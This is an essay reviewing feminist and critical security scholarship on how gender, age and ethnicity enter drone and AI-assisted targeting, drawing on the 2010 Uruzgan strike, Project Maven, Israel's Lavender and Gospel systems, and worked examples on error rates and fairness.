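# Gender, race and algorithmic warfare: the arguments of feminist and critical security scholars

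## How do sex, age and ethnicity come to mark a person as a target?

Algorithmic warfare is the use of software to find, rank or attack targets in war. Feminist and critical security scholars argue that this software, like the armed drones that came before it, brings ideas about gender and race into decisions about whom to kill. Feminist security studies examines how ideas about men and women shape war, including whom soldiers see as a threat and whom they see as needing protection. Science and technology studies examines how people build their assumptions into machines, and how those machines affect what people notice and do.

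An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. In *Targeting People*, a 2019 policy note for the British campaign group Article 36, Maya Brehm describes how an autonomous weapon works. Sensors collect data, algorithms compare the data with a stored description of a target, and the weapon applies force before any person has looked at the data. The stored description is a target profile, the set of observable features that a system or crew treats as marking a target. A profile of a person has to rely on stand-ins such as outline, gesture or clothing.

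The crew of an armed drone watch video from the aircraft and fire the missile themselves. They too can work from a profile, most plainly in a signature strike, which is an attack on people whose identity is unknown but whose behaviour matches a pattern that analysts take to indicate a fighter. (Officials call an attack on a named individual a personality strike.)

The four most relevant scholars here write about different systems, and an argument about one system may not hold for another. Heather Roff writes about military robots, especially humanoid ones, and the ideas of gender in their design. Lauren Wilcox writes about armed drones operated by human crews, with a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, as her main case. Lucy Suchman writes about decision-support software, such as the US military's Project Maven, and disputes the claim that AI makes targeting accurate. Elke Schwarz, partly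 in work with Neil Renic, argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise people by leading soldiers to treat them as objects or data points, which weakens moral restraint against harming them.

### A label older than the software

"Military-age male" is a US military label for a man or boy whom soldiers judge old enough to fight, whether or not he is a fighter. In *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, Sarah Shoker (2018) studied the label's use in manuals, official statements and pseudonymous interviews with people who had taken part in counterinsurgency or worked in the drone programme. She traces the label back at least to the Vietnam War. Colin Powell recalled in his memoirs that a helicopter pilot who spotted a suspicious-looking peasant would fire in front of him, and that if the man moved, the crew took this as a sign of hostile intent and fired at him. Before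 the 2004 assault on Fallujah, in Iraq, US forces allowed women and children to leave the city but not men aged 16 to 55.

Soldiers use the label to decide whom to watch, stop and question, and Shoker says it is not a synonym for "combatant". In violent parts of Afghanistan, for example, patrols lined up all the "fighting-age males" of a village to scan their eyes and fingerprints. The label could also influence decisions to fire. One former participant told Shoker that a person's sex and the fact that he had a gun had both informed a decision to launch a drone strike. It is hard to say how often sex made the difference, because these are the recollections of a few people and the US government had never released its criteria for signature strikes when Shoker finished her study.

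The army's own manual put the protection of civilians first, yet the army treated many of them as suspects. Shoker thinks hypocrisy explains little of this. Insurgents wear no uniform, and drone crews cannot see from the air who belongs to an armed group. But her interviewees said that after enough hours of drone video they could tell men from women by gait and clothing. Officials who had to sort a population by risk therefore used sex as a marker because they could see it, and an old idea made that choice feel natural. Following the political theorist Helen Kinsella, Shoker finds the idea in Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, who held that women were innocent in war because he thought them incapable of directing one. She also complains that other scholars, including Wilcox, cite gender and race without showing which features the crews look for. The complaint is fair, although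 official secrecy limits how much anyone can show.

The label "military-age male" suggests a more settled age range than exists. Shoker puts the lower limit at 16. The Pentagon released its three youngest prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, aged 13 to 15, but refused to release minors aged 16 and over. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that counted drone deaths, treated everyone under 18 as a child. A 17-year-old boy who was killed could therefore be listed as a military-age male in one count and as a child in another.

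Ethnicity plays a less direct part, since the label names only sex and age. Scholars call a group racialized when others treat its members as a race and attribute traits such as dangerousness to that race. Shoker's interviewees had heard something close to this, that differences between Western and Islamic ways of fighting justified treating minors as legitimate targets. Local custom also matters, because in the tribal areas of Pakistan and Yemen a gun can be a sign of manhood, and a crew that does not know this may see only an armed man. But the men also lived where armed groups operated, and the evidence does not show whether the presumption against them was based on place, religion or perceived race.

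### The 2012 report and the government's answer

The label became a public controversy on 29 May 2012, when Jo Becker and Scott Shane (2012) reported in the *New York Times* article *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* that President Obama had accepted a disputed method of counting civilian deaths from drone strikes. According to several administration officials, the method in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence cleared them after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, arguing that al-Qaeda was a paranoid organisation and that people found with its senior members were probably involved. Others in the government disagreed, and one official said, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

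Becker and Shane described a rule for classifying the dead, not for choosing whom to attack. Shoker's summary, that the administration excluded all military-age males from the count of civilian deaths, also omits the exception for men whom intelligence later cleared. The exception may have made little difference in practice, because somebody has to look for the evidence that clears a dead man, and one of Shoker's interviewees said that nobody was on the ground counting bodies.

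Dan Robinson's *White House Responds to Report on Obama's Role in Targeted Killings* (2012) reported that when journalists asked about the method, the press secretary, Jay Carney, stressed the president's wish to avoid civilian casualties and declined to go into specifics. An anonymous official gave more detail in ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*. The official said it was "not wrong" that the government assumed all fighting-age males were involved if they were in a house where it knew people were making explosives or plotting an attack. This assumption is narrower than the one in the *Times* because it depends on the government knowing what was happening in the house.

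The White House denied this a year later, in a footnote to its *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force in Counterterrorism*. It stated that males of military age may be non-combatants, and that not all of them in the vicinity of a target count as combatants. Chris Woods (2013), of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, thought this might mark a major change. Ben Emmerson, then investigating drone strikes for the United Nations, welcomed it for dispelling the myth that the United States was entitled to treat every man of military age as a combatant. Neither reading establishes what analysts had done until then, and the footnote's wording still allows a weaker presumption against men.

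The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, repeated the denial in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). ODNI added that it counted people as non-combatants when there was too little basis to call them combatants, which is the reverse of the 2012 method. It reported 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths and 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths from 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015.

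Outside counts of civilian deaths were much higher. *‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes*, by the British research group Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), compares the official figures with the Bureau's estimate of 380 to 801 civilian deaths. The total death counts were fairly close, at 2,436 by the government's count and 2,753 by the Bureau's, so most of the dispute is about who the dead were. The totals are consistent with both AOAV's explanation, which attributes the gap in civilian deaths to the "military-age male" label, and ODNI's, which attributes it to secret intelligence that outsiders lack and to propaganda in local news reports.

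The sex of the dead does not settle the matter either. AOAV counts 607 men, 3 women and 101 children among the people killed in Pakistan whom the Bureau had named. It concludes that men made up about 99.6% of the dead, but this leaves out the children. With them included, adult men made up about 85%. We would expect a high figure if the strikes mostly killed fighters, but also if analysts mostly assumed that men were fighters.

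### Where sex enters the legal decision

A person's sex can affect two judgments that international humanitarian law, the law governing how wars are fought, requires of attackers. The central one is distinction, which means telling fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out this rule, and the United States accepts it as customary law, according to *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025). A planned attack that passes this test must also meet the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

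When commanders decide whom to target, they may require less evidence against a man than against a woman. Just Security's *Embedding Gender in International Humanitarian Law* says that in signature strikes, attackers apply the legal requirements rigorously before targeting a woman but seem to apply a lower standard to young civilian men.

When planners next estimate civilian harm, they readily count women and children as civilians but may leave out men. For example, in a house with one known commander, two women, three children and four unidentified men, they would count nine civilians at risk if they included the four men and five if they didn't. An officer who would refuse a strike at the first figure might approve it at the second. Shoker quotes a former head of the Israeli military's international law division who asked himself whether a man of combatant age should count as a civilian,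 and if so for more or for less. AOAV recounts a case from Yemen in which the CIA was hunting a suspect in the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*. Women and children left his compound in a separate car, and the CIA then struck, although it had not identified everyone who remained with him.

Parts of the targeting process can also disadvantage women. Just Security points out that commanders may count the safety of their own soldiers, most of whom are men, as part of the military advantage and weigh it against the lives of civilians, who in battle areas are often disproportionately women. The choice of weapon also matters. In Syria between 2011 and 2016, shelling and aerial bombardment caused 75% of violent deaths among civilian women and 49% among civilian men.

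Under the law, a person's sex does not make them a target. Article 50 of the Protocol defines civilians as everyone who is not a combatant and does not mention gender. In principle, as Brehm explains in her work for the NGO Article 36, attackers may target only members of a state's armed forces, members of an armed group with a continuous fighting role, and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. If in doubt, attackers must presume that a person is protected. The law also prohibits adverse distinction, meaning worse treatment on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Brehm does not claim that every use of sex in targeting is unlawful, but she argues that differences in treatment need an objective justification, which is especially hard to give for a trait that people cannot easily change.

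### Evidence, proof and a learned habit

Critics of these practices often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence. The mildest is that analysts use sex as evidence that someone is a fighter. In a hypothetical village of 1,000 people, 250 are men of military age, and 20 of those men are the village's only fighters. A villager picked at random has a 2% chance of being a fighter, while a man of military age picked at random has an 8% chance. Sex is therefore informative, but 230 of the 250 men, or 92%, are civilians.

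The claim that analysts treat sex as sufficient proof is much stronger. In the village, this would mean treating all 250 men as fighters and being wrong about 230 of them. Shoker cites a very clear case, testimony from a military hearing that one US platoon in Iraq had orders to kill all military-age males who were not actively surrendering. The 2012 counting method comes close, although it also required the person to be in a strike zone. In most of the other examples, soldiers wanted further evidence, but less of it because the person was male. Powell's helicopter crews waited for the man to move, but almost anyone under fire will move.

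The last claim is that a machine learns one of these habits from people. Suppose that strikes on the village kill ten men, two of them fighters, and that analysts record all ten as fighters. Software trained on those records will associate being male with being a fighter. If engineers test it against the same records, it will score ten out of ten, although it is right about only two of the men. Deleting sex from the data may not help, because height, gait and clothing carry much of the same information. Just Security adds that each new strike would supply more biased data, so the error could grow.

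This account of how the habit could pass into software is sound, but there is little direct evidence that it has done so in targeting. Shoker describes SKYNET, an American surveillance programme that used more than 80 factors, including travel and relationships, to identify suspected insurgents. Its highest score went to Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who travelled to interview insurgents and so moved as they did. The profiling error was serious, but it came from his movements and not, as far as is known, from his sex.

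In March 2026 a Geneva security institute brought together 36 military lawyers, officials, technologists and scholars. DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) summarises their discussion. Speakers warned that AI systems might systematically over-identify men as combatants, and that a system might miss civilians, for instance by failing to recognise a minority dialect. They gave no error rate for either problem. DCAF also noted that nobody had yet presented evidence that the safeguards needed to keep such systems within the law are possible.

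## Is gender in the robot's body or in how people are seen as targets?

Heather Roff looks for gender in the robot's body. In 2013, writing as Heather Roff-Perkins on the politics blog the Monkey Cage, she asked why the makers of two humanoid robots then in development for the US military had given them masculine bodies. The robots were SAFFiR, a Navy robot for fighting shipboard fires, and Atlas, a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Both were tall and broad-shouldered, with a V-shaped torso.

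Engineers might answer that a male-looking robot would frighten an enemy more, or that a female-looking one would suit translation or interrogation. Roff rejects both answers because they repeat traditional ideas of what men and women are for. She also accuses the designers of essentialism, the belief that men and women have fixed natures rooted in their bodies. A robot has no sex, so designers who want a masculine one must copy male anatomy, and in doing so they equate being masculine with having a male body. (The toy company WowWee had gone as far as giving its FemiSapien robot breasts and high heels.)

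Roff also fears that if the ideal fighter looks like a man, people may conclude that war is men's business. Where they also regard fighting as the mark of a good citizen, they may conclude the same about politics. She does not accuse the engineers of intending this, and says she cannot tell what image they had in mind.

*Gendering a Warbot* (Roff, 2016) applies the argument to the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition to build robots that could carry out complex tasks in dangerous places designed for humans. The teams gave their robots humanoid bodies, names and roles, and Roff argues that all three choices conveyed ideas about gender. She predicts that people will see masculine humanoids as the ideal fighters and give feminine ones research or humanitarian work. This would reinforce the old division of labour between men and women in armed forces, politics and society, even as armies adopt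 policies to include women.

Roff compares this robot with the cyborg of Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science. A cyborg is a mixture of human and machine, such as a person with a pacemaker. Haraway hoped that by blurring the line between nature and technology, the cyborg would weaken the belief that nature assigns men and women their places. Roff argues that the autonomous humanoid goes beyond even Haraway's cyborg and strengthens gender hierarchy instead of freeing people from it.

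This argument is about design, and little of it concerns targeting. In the 2013 post, Roff set aside the robot's artificial intelligence and said she was concerned only with its body for the moment. But a robot's shape doesn't determine how it selects targets, since a broad-shouldered robot could apply the same standard of evidence to men and women, and a metal box on tracks could carry a target profile that treats every man as a fighter.

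Her forecast has hardly had a chance to come true, because ten years after the article, the armed robots that militaries use in large numbers are mostly aircraft, boats and wheeled or tracked vehicles, which don't have humanlike bodies. Her own examples also fit the forecast poorly. SAFFiR fought fires, and the Challenge called for work in damaged buildings, so male-looking robots were already doing the kind of rescue work she expected feminine ones to do. Another explanation for the robots' arms and legs is that people build doors, ladders and tools for human bodies, though this doesn't explain the robots' names. To test the rest of her argument, researchers would have to find out whether soldiers see such robots as male, and whether working with them changes what soldiers think of women in combat.

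### Wilcox's reply and her own argument

Lauren Wilcox replied to the post within weeks in *Do Cyborgs Dream of Electric Femme-Bots?* (2013). Wilcox agreed that gender mattered in military technology but thought Roff had treated the link between masculinity and machines as stable. Some stereotypes of violence are feminine. The femme fatale uses men's desire for her to destroy them, as the humanlike robot Six does in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* when she seduces a scientist to get into a defence computer. Wilcox adds that people often describe female suicide bombers in similar terms. A military robot with a feminine body could therefore fit an old story about violence as well as a robot with a masculine body could.

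Wilcox's other example comes from actual warfare, where some people call drones "guardian angels" because they keep watch while soldiers sleep. Many feminists argue that societies respect the people they protect, traditionally women, less than their protectors. On this view, a drone overhead puts male soldiers in the feminine position. Wilcox also sees the robot in high heels differently. She thinks its absurdity might help people see how artificial gender rules are for humans.

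The femme fatale is a good objection to Roff's neat sorting of robots into masculine fighters and feminine helpers, which Roff nevertheless kept in 2016. It does not refute Roff's observation that the actual robots looked male. The guardian-angel example is weaker, since Wilcox gives no evidence that anyone respects soldiers less for having a drone above them. Her most useful point is that we should look at drones, which were already in use, rather than humanoid fighters, which were prototypes. A drone is a large arrangement of cameras, weapons, communications and people, and she thought it a better example of a cyborg than any robot.

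Wilcox developed this in *Embodying algorithmic war* (2017), where she calls drone warfare "both embodied and embodying". It is embodied because it depends on the bodies of the crew and of the people they watch, and embodying because it defines what kind of bodies people have, for instance when a figure on a screen is classed as a military-age male. She distinguishes algorithmic, visual and affective routes by which this happens, which are roughly sorting by data and software, watching by camera, and the feelings that influence what people see.

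Wilcox argues that these routes together produce gendered and racialized bodies and so make possible a "necropolitics of massacre". Necropolitics is the political theorist Achille Mbembe's term for the power to decide who may live and who must die. Wilcox also concludes that people are mistaken to expect algorithms to rid security work of prejudice, because gender remains and serves the violence. Her main evidence is the Uruzgan strike.

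### The strike in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan troops were searching the village of Khod for a Taliban explosives factory. They had intercepted radio messages calling fighters together to attack them. A gunship spotted three vehicles a few miles away. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for more than three hours, while analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent typed messages.

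The *Los Angeles Times* used freedom-of-information law to obtain the military's transcript of what the crew said, and Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published it in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Holder (2021) examines it closely in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, a study for Article 36. At 04:55, before the drone had arrived, the air controller with the ground troops said that the vehicles were "bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough to engage.

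The passengers were in fact Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had long persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety. *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, a post on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, lists among them men looking for work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers and people taking their children to visit relatives.

At first the drone crew called the people they were watching "individuals", "passengers" or "guys". According to Gregory in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the crew began to speak of "MAMs", or military-age males, at 05:34, when the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw a rifle. Two minutes later the screeners reported a child. The camera operator swore and said he doubted that they had "kids out at this hour". When the screeners added that the child was helping the men load a vehicle, the pilot said that this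 made him guilty. By 05:38 the screeners had counted two children, but the pilot radioed the ground troops that there were two "possible" children, a word the screeners had not used.

At 07:38 the pilot passed on a count of 21 military-age males, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about twelve, the pilot said "adolescents" and then "early teens", and the controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder points out that the wording changed over these roughly two minutes while the situation on the ground stayed the same.

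Two Kiowa helicopters attacked at about 08:46. According to the *Los Angeles Times*' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the drone did not fire, and the helicopter crews stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children. The drone crew took longer to accept that women and children were there. At 08:53, according to the extracts in Gregory's *Eyes in the sky*, they wondered whether some of the survivors were wearing burqas. The pilot answered that they had identified everyone as male, and the camera operator said that one person had jewellery "like a girl" but was not one. At 09:10 the crew's intelligence coordinator reported women and children.

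Nobody in the vehicles was armed. Village elders named 23 dead, the figure Wilcox uses, while US investigators counted 15 or 16. Another 12 people were wounded, including a woman and three children.

### What part did gender play?

The count made at 07:38 is the strongest evidence for Wilcox's reading. More than an hour earlier, the vehicles had stopped for dawn prayers while the drone was filming, and a woman who survived recalled that both men and women had got out. Poor video might explain why nobody recognised the women, but not why analysts counted people as men when they could not make them out. Shoker's interviewees thought that watching for a long time let them tell the sexes apart, but in Uruzgan more than three hours was not enough. After the strike, the count even became a reason to disbelieve what the crew could see.

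The helicopter crews stopped firing because they saw women's clothes, although the men in the vehicles were civilians too. Perceived sex therefore affected who lived, at least once the attack had begun.

But many of the crew's mistakes had nothing to do with gender. They saw rifles that did not exist. When they could not find weapons, the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their "man dresses". When the vehicles turned away from the troops, the crew and the controller suspected that they were circling round to attack from the side. Holder explains these errors by the rules of engagement, which allowed a strike only if the vehicles showed hostile intent. In practice, the crew had to find weapons, adult men and threatening movement, and because they already believed they were watching the Taliban, they had every incentive to find all three. Holder does not think that they knowingly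 lied about the children.

His explanation and Wilcox's fit together fairly well. Pressure to meet the rules explains why the crew wanted a certain answer, and the habit of treating men as likely fighters explains why "21 males and no females" helped. The rules of engagement did not use the term "military-age male". But Holder's account suggests that removing the habit might not have saved the convoy, because the crew could still have relied on the supposed rifles and flanking. The US investigation gives some reason to think that better information would have mattered, because it found that the crew had failed to pass on screeners' assessments that could have prevented the strike.

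Gregory admires Wilcox's work but raises a problem with the word "algorithmic". In *Eyes in the sky* he finds little sign that anyone used algorithms or harvested phone data to pick out these vehicles. Some talk of a wanted man on board was probably based on radio chatter. The air controller treated the intercepted messages as a sign that the vehicles were hostile, but Gregory finds no clear link between those messages and the convoy. The crew judged by eye that the vehicles' movements formed a hostile pattern, so Gregory considers this in effect a signature strike. Wilcox's term would still fit if "algorithm" meant any fixed procedure that sorts people by visible features. The crew's search for weapons, men and suspicious movement would then qualify, but so would a soldier's checklist at a roadblock, and we would learn little about software from the case. Uruzgan is good evidence that people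 carry ideas about gender into targeting, but other cases are needed to support the claim that algorithms preserve those ideas.

Gregory also objects to the idea of a single military gaze. The screeners in Florida and staff at a command centre in Kandahar read the video more cautiously than the drone crew did. When the day shift took over in Kandahar, an officer called in a military lawyer, and the staff agreed to send more helicopters to stop the vehicles and find out who was inside, but the strike happened first. The caution of both groups shows that neither the technology nor military culture forced everyone to see an enemy. However, the screeners' disagreement with the crew was about children. The pilot attributed the count of 21 men and no females to the screeners, and according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*, the official report said that no women had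 been seen in the vehicles. The mistake about women was more widely shared than the mistake about children, which supports Wilcox's argument.

The transcript is also incomplete. In a separate study, *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, Holder uses ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that examines how people make sense of their work as they do it. He warns against using the transcript to explain the whole drone programme. The military made it by merging the crew's intercom with their radio traffic, so it contains everything the crew said but only what others said to them over the radio. The commander who authorised the strike and the many other people involved are largely missing, although keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours takes around 210 staff.

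Holder shows how this can mislead with a remark made just before the attack, when the camera operator told the intelligence coordinator, "Remember, Killchain!" In military manuals, the kill chain is the process from finding a target to destroying it. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, in his book *Kill Chain*, took the remark as a reminder to focus on the task. But a safety observer in the room told investigators that crews typed the phrase into their chat room to keep irrelevant messages out. The callous jokes in the transcript may be similarly poor evidence of why the strike happened. The passages about children are better evidence, because the pilot radioed those descriptions to the people deciding whether to attack.

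### Race, and whether computation leaves such categories behind

Jamie Allinson's *The Necropolitics of Drones* (2015) applied the idea of necropolitics to drones two years before Wilcox did, with race at the centre. Gregory quotes Allinson's view that everyone categorised as a military-age male is taken to "pose a lethal threat". Race and gender explain different parts of what happened in Uruzgan. Because all the passengers were Afghans, race alone cannot explain why the crew cared so much whether one was a man, a woman or a child. But the crew also thought a group of travellers at prayer looked like the Taliban, which gender alone cannot explain. One of the crew said of the praying, "That's what they do," and the jibe about "man dresses" was a remark of the same kind.

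The remarks are plainly prejudiced, but it is less clear how much prejudice caused the suspicion. The Afghan soldiers in Khod were suspicious too. They told the Americans that nobody came down from there at night with lights on, and that they had seen Taliban reinforcements arrive in a similar way. The intercepted messages also gave grounds for suspicion, so an unprejudiced crew might also have suspected the vehicles at 5 a.m. Prejudice better explains the suspicion later in the morning, when the crew kept treating ordinary acts such as praying as evidence of guilt.

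In a passage that Gregory quotes, the legal scholar Christiane Wilke writes that civilians must prove their status by moving in ways that fit what distant viewers expect of their gender and race. The Hazara families travelled in the dark and kept together because they feared the Taliban, not knowing that these precautions made them look like Taliban to the people watching.

Mike Hill doubts that race and gender are still the right categories. Brandimarte (2023), in *Book Review*, summarizes Hill's *On Posthuman War*, which covers military uses of demography, anthropology and neuroscience. Hill argues that computers break identity into so many changing pieces that fixed groups lose their importance. The US census, for example, now allows countless combinations of ethnic categories, and a state that sees identity as this fluid can treat any citizen as a potential target. Military planners care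 less about a person's community than about measurable things such as terrain or brain activity. Brandimarte contrasts this with Wilcox's view that gender still matters in data-driven warfare.

Uruzgan does not support Hill, because the people involved sorted the passengers into men, women and children, and the sorting had consequences. But the case involved too little computation to refute him. Brandimarte has a better objection, that counting people and ranking them by race have often gone together. Slave traders entered Black people in their books as numbered stock, and critics of predictive policing find racial violence in its calculations today. A military system that never stored the words "male" or "Hazara" could still single out the same people by their movements or clothes. Finding out whether it did would require comparing its errors across those groups, and the Uruzgan transcript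 contains no such comparison.

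## Would more accurate or less biased systems answer the objection?

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thinks a more basic problem would remain even if a military found that its software made more errors about men or Hazaras than about other people, and corrected the fault. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), she argues that officials who praise accurate weapons confuse whether a missile hits the point chosen for it with whether the people there are legitimate targets. The helicopters in Uruzgan hit the vehicles their crews aimed at, but the people inside were civilians.

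Suchman builds on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how engineers came to describe nuclear missiles as accurate. Those missiles were aimed at known military sites, so accuracy meant landing close to them. Counterterrorism forces have to work out who the target is, and better guidance does not help with that. Suchman also recalls that critics of American missile defence pointed out in the 1980s that engineers can verify that a program meets its specification even if the specification is wrong about the world. Similarly, a test can show that targeting software finds everyone analysts would label a threat without showing that the analysts are right.

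### From video to threat

Suchman's main example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon announced in April 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video. People labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, to train software to identify objects such as vehicles, buildings and people. The Pentagon disclosed little about the categories, and Suchman asks what, for instance, makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck". Google worked on the project from late 2017. After its employees protested, the company announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. The technology firms Anduril and Palantir later took on the work.

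Finding a truck in a video is much easier than deciding whether it is a threat. One method for deciding this is activity-based intelligence. Because fighters and civilians look alike, analysts search for suspicious behaviour instead. They establish what normal activity looks like in a place, and software flags whatever departs from that pattern. The software treats activity as movement, and movement as change between video frames. It can measure movement and departures from the pattern, but not why somebody is travelling. It would probably have flagged the Hazara families' convoy, which was on the road before dawn.

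Suchman adds that US forces had loosened their idea of a threat, so that a person's association with a suspect category could be enough, without evidence that they were planning an attack. If a military defines threats by association and stereotype, software will apply that definition to more people in less time. Suchman concludes that automation "can only serve to exacerbate" operations that are already discriminatory and indiscriminate. She calls them discriminatory because they rely on profiling, mostly by ethnicity and behaviour (for gender, she draws on Wilcox), and indiscriminate because they escape the law and political accountability. Lawyers use "indiscriminate" more narrowly, chiefly for attacks that are not directed at a specific military target.

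Her figures come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which counted 3,341 people killed by US drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. It identified 52 of them, or 1.6%, as high-value targets, 190 as children and 534 as other civilians. The remaining 2,565, or 77%, were listed only as "other". Official claims of precision are hard to believe when outsiders could not tell who most of the dead were. But "other" may include many fighters, so the figures do not give an error rate. They also cannot show that automation makes targeting worse, because human analysts chose the targets in all of these strikes, which came before Maven.

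The phrase "can only" is therefore too strong. A program that reliably recognised children might have supported the screeners in Uruzgan, although the pilot might have played down its report as he did theirs. Suchman is more convincing when she says that no improvement in recognising objects will show an officer which of them are threats.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 provides much better evidence about software. Israel has used a system called the Gospel to list buildings to attack and one called Lavender to rate people. Both are decision-support systems, since people still approve the strikes. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces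 had struck more than 22,000 targets.

Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred how Lavender probably works from a presentation and a book by two Israeli intelligence officers. The software starts with people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group. It learns what they have in common, then scores other residents of Gaza by how closely they resemble them. It has no list of confirmed civilians to learn from. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a possible target. The book's examples of suspicious features include being in a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phone or address, which people fleeing their homes may well do.

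The fullest account of how officers used the system is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that at its peak Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data.

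This is the best support for Suchman's argument, because Lavender would still have picked out rescue workers even if engineers had made it match its labels perfectly. It is also more direct evidence than anything from the drone programme that people's loose categories can pass into targeting software, although here the categories were loose about people's jobs rather than their sex.

According to the investigation, when people reviewed the results, the only check the army required before bombing a "junior" target's house was that the target was male. The army believed that Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. If the target was a man, B. could approve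 the strike, subject to an estimate of how many civilians it would kill.

The check could not identify civilian men. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, who would then be bombed at home with his family. Being male was not enough to put someone on the list, but once a man was on it, nothing in the review could take him off. The American counting method reported in 2012 treated dead men in much the same way.

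The popular claim that Israeli officers checked only whether a target was male applies to supposed junior militants early in the war, not to senior commanders. The sources differ about timing. The magazine reports that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two.

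The Israeli military rejects the account. It told the *Guardian* that it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Its denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the presentation that Human Rights Watch studied, in which a senior officer in the signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool is either Lavender or one built on the same technology.

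The evidence on the male check consists of anonymous officers' accounts and a conflicting statement of what the rules required, but officers in a hurry can ignore rules. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems, but judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

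Suchman had reached a similar view a few months earlier, writing about the Gospel for the AI Now Institute, an American research group. She argued that in Gaza the case for AI targeting had shifted from precision to the rate of destruction. She quoted an Israeli military spokesman, Daniel Hagari, who said of the bombing that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Hagari was describing the bombing as a whole rather than the software, so the officers' accounts of Lavender are stronger evidence for her argument. B. said his superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days when the list ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores.

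### What equal error rates would do

An invented example helps separate accuracy from fairness. A district of 10,000 men and 10,000 women has 200 fighters, 190 of them men. The chance that a randomly chosen person is a fighter is 1%, rising to 1.9% if that person is a man, so sex is informative but far from proof that someone is a fighter.

Suppose a system screens only men. It catches 90% of the male fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the other men. Critics object that it treats men as suspects because they are men, so the army extends it to women, with the same error rates.

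| Group screened | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 171 | about 490 | 26% |
| Women | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| Everyone | 180 | about 990 | 15% |

Even when the system screens only men, it flags nearly three civilians for every fighter. Fighters are so rare that a small percentage of civilians outnumbers a large percentage of fighters. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman, described a related problem in a 2017 speech that Suchman quotes. He said terrorism is much harder for AI to learn than traffic because it is so rare that there is little data to train on.

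Screening women makes the treatment of civilians more equal, since a civilian of either sex now has a 5% chance of being flagged. It also puts about 500 more civilians in danger to find nine more fighters. An army could reach the same equality by demanding better evidence against men, which would lower the error rate for them. For nine in ten of the flagged men to be fighters, the system could wrongly flag only about one civilian man in 500, instead of one in 20.

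The check on Lavender's targets could remove the table's second row by rejecting every woman on the list. That would spare about 500 civilians, a large benefit, but it would not protect the 490 men.

Equal error rates are only one idea of fairness. In the example, a flagged man is far more likely to be a fighter than a flagged woman is, so an officer who treats the two flags alike gives women worse protection. As long as fighters are more common among men and the system makes mistakes, engineers generally cannot equalise both the error rates and the probability that a flagged person is a fighter.

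*Does Military AI Have Gender?* (Chandler 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), discusses a similar dispute over an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. A 2016 study found that the program was twice as likely to rate Black people as high risk and that it overstated the risk posed by women. The company behind the program answered that its method was statistically accurate and that the differences came from inequalities in society. Both sides' figures could be correct without settling whether the program was fair.

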